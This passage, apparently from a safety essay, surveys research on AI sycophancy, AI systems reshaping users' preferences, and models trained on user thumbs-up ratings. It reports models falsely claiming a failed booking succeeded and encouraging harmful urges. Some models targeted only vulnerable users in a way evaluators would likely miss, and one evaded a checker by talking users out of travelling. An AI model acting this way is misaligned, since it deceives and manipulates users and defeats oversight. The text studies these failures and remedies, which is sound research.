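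*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 factual questions. The models answered 57% correctly on average when given only the question. When the user added a wrong answer in the form "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", accuracy fell to 28%. It fell less, to 41%, when the user attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert.

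Every model tended to follow the user's opinion. Larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions but no better at correcting their own mistakes. Seo and colleagues also told the models that the answer was for a very important project or that the user was just curious, but this changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found something similar in five models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. A plain statement of the wrong answer swayed them 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to what other people think. The exact rates depend on the test, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy.

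In these tests the user influences the model, but the model's reply can then influence the user. Suppose a manager is right 70% of the time about which meeting she needs to cancel. She says "We think it's the budget meeting, don't we?", the assistant agrees, and she then confirms it. If the assistant treats the confirmation as a second, independent statement, its confidence rises from 70% to about 84%, although neither has learned anything.

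### Changing what people want

Assistance games usually assume that what the person wants stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the AI's actions can change the reward function the person uses to judge those actions.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first, so he values the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at 100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, an AI that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will expose him whenever it has at least three opportunities, because the total is then positive (800 for ten exposures).

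Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if the AI meets him after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will follow the same rule and keep him one. The rule can also make people unhappy. In another example, Derek wants above all to become a poet but would hate being one. An AI that follows his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for whose preferences should count:

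| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The AI shapes them to be easier to satisfy |
| Those they have at the end | Any influence is fine if they end up satisfied |
| Those they had at the start | The AI holds them to wishes they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on these, and may still influence them |
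| Their preferences at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be unable to do anything useful |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | The AI may offer clickbait, which people soon regret |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All those they could come to have, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | The AI may be unable to act |

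They include Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition among the rules that choose one set of preferences as correct.

To avoid manipulation, an AI would need to know which changes to a person's wants are acceptable, and the numbers in Bob's case aren't enough to decide that. The same numbers would fit a child who hates violin lessons at first and later loves them, and many people would approve of a teacher who got the child through the early lessons. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows exactly what each version of the person wants. A real system would have to learn this, which makes the problem harder.

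Ordinary use of AI can change people's preferences even if nobody intends it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the share of participants who preferred to discuss personal matters with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% after a month of daily use. The shift was larger among people assigned personal conversations than among those assigned other topics. Participants may have learned that the AI was more helpful than they expected, which would be a good reason to change their minds. But a developer who then asked them whether they wanted more such conversations would be measuring a preference its product had helped create.

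*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respect unusual values. For example, a simulated user who cares a lot about palindromes might have to choose between palindromes and money. The benchmark checked whether the model helped the user choose on their own terms or steered them towards the money. Anthropic's models supported human agency the most across six kinds of behaviour, but the least on this one. A low score doesn't prove manipulation, because a user might appreciate a reminder about the money.

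### Training on users' approval

A developer can unintentionally train a model to manipulate people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now outdated model. They repeatedly had it talk to users played by other language models, collected the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained it to produce more of what the users liked. The conversations began from 128,000 prompts in 28 settings.

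In some conversations, the user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded. It got a better answer by changing what the user believed. In other conversations, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage these urges within a few rounds of training, even though it had already been through safety training.

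Williams and colleagues then set up these therapy-like conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, and gave them harmful advice and everyone else appropriate advice. An evaluator who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none that involved these users. The model also scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

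Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, also became more harmful when trained this way. The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers acknowledged that some of their settings were unrealistic. The results therefore show that this kind of training can produce harmful behavior, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

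The simplest remedy is to fix in advance who will answer. This stops the agent from searching for a person who will say "death", but the chosen person may be wrong or unavailable. The agent can still choose the timing and wording of the question, and it may avoid asking if it expects an unfavorable answer.

Uninfluenceable learning removes the motive for all of these. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, which could write the reward itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering, because a forged note is not evidence of what that person would have written.

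This protection requires designers to define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as the person asked, and the agent has to estimate an answer that nobody will ever give. A learning process that people can change while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. The agent would also disregard what a person has come to want through its good advice, except as a clue to what she would have wanted without it. Carroll and colleagues list a rule that counts only the preferences people would have had without the AI, and it has a similar drawback.

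Developers can also have a human or another AI check the answers. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the checker was less likely to catch. They also tried mixing in ordinary safety training data. Even at 75% of the data, this didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Human checkers could catch some of what an AI checker misses, but they take time and get tired, like the users who approve commands without reading them.

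Training against sycophancy reduces some forms more than others. The method in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) made five models 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to adopt an answer suggested in the question, but only 0 to 4 points less likely to give in to a follow-up challenge.

Another option is to ask the same question, in neutral words, of similar people who haven't dealt with the AI. A large difference between the groups would suggest that the AI had influenced the answers, though it wouldn't show whether the influence was bad. This could work for a question about what most customers want, but not for the Tuesday meeting, because only the manager knows which meeting she meant.
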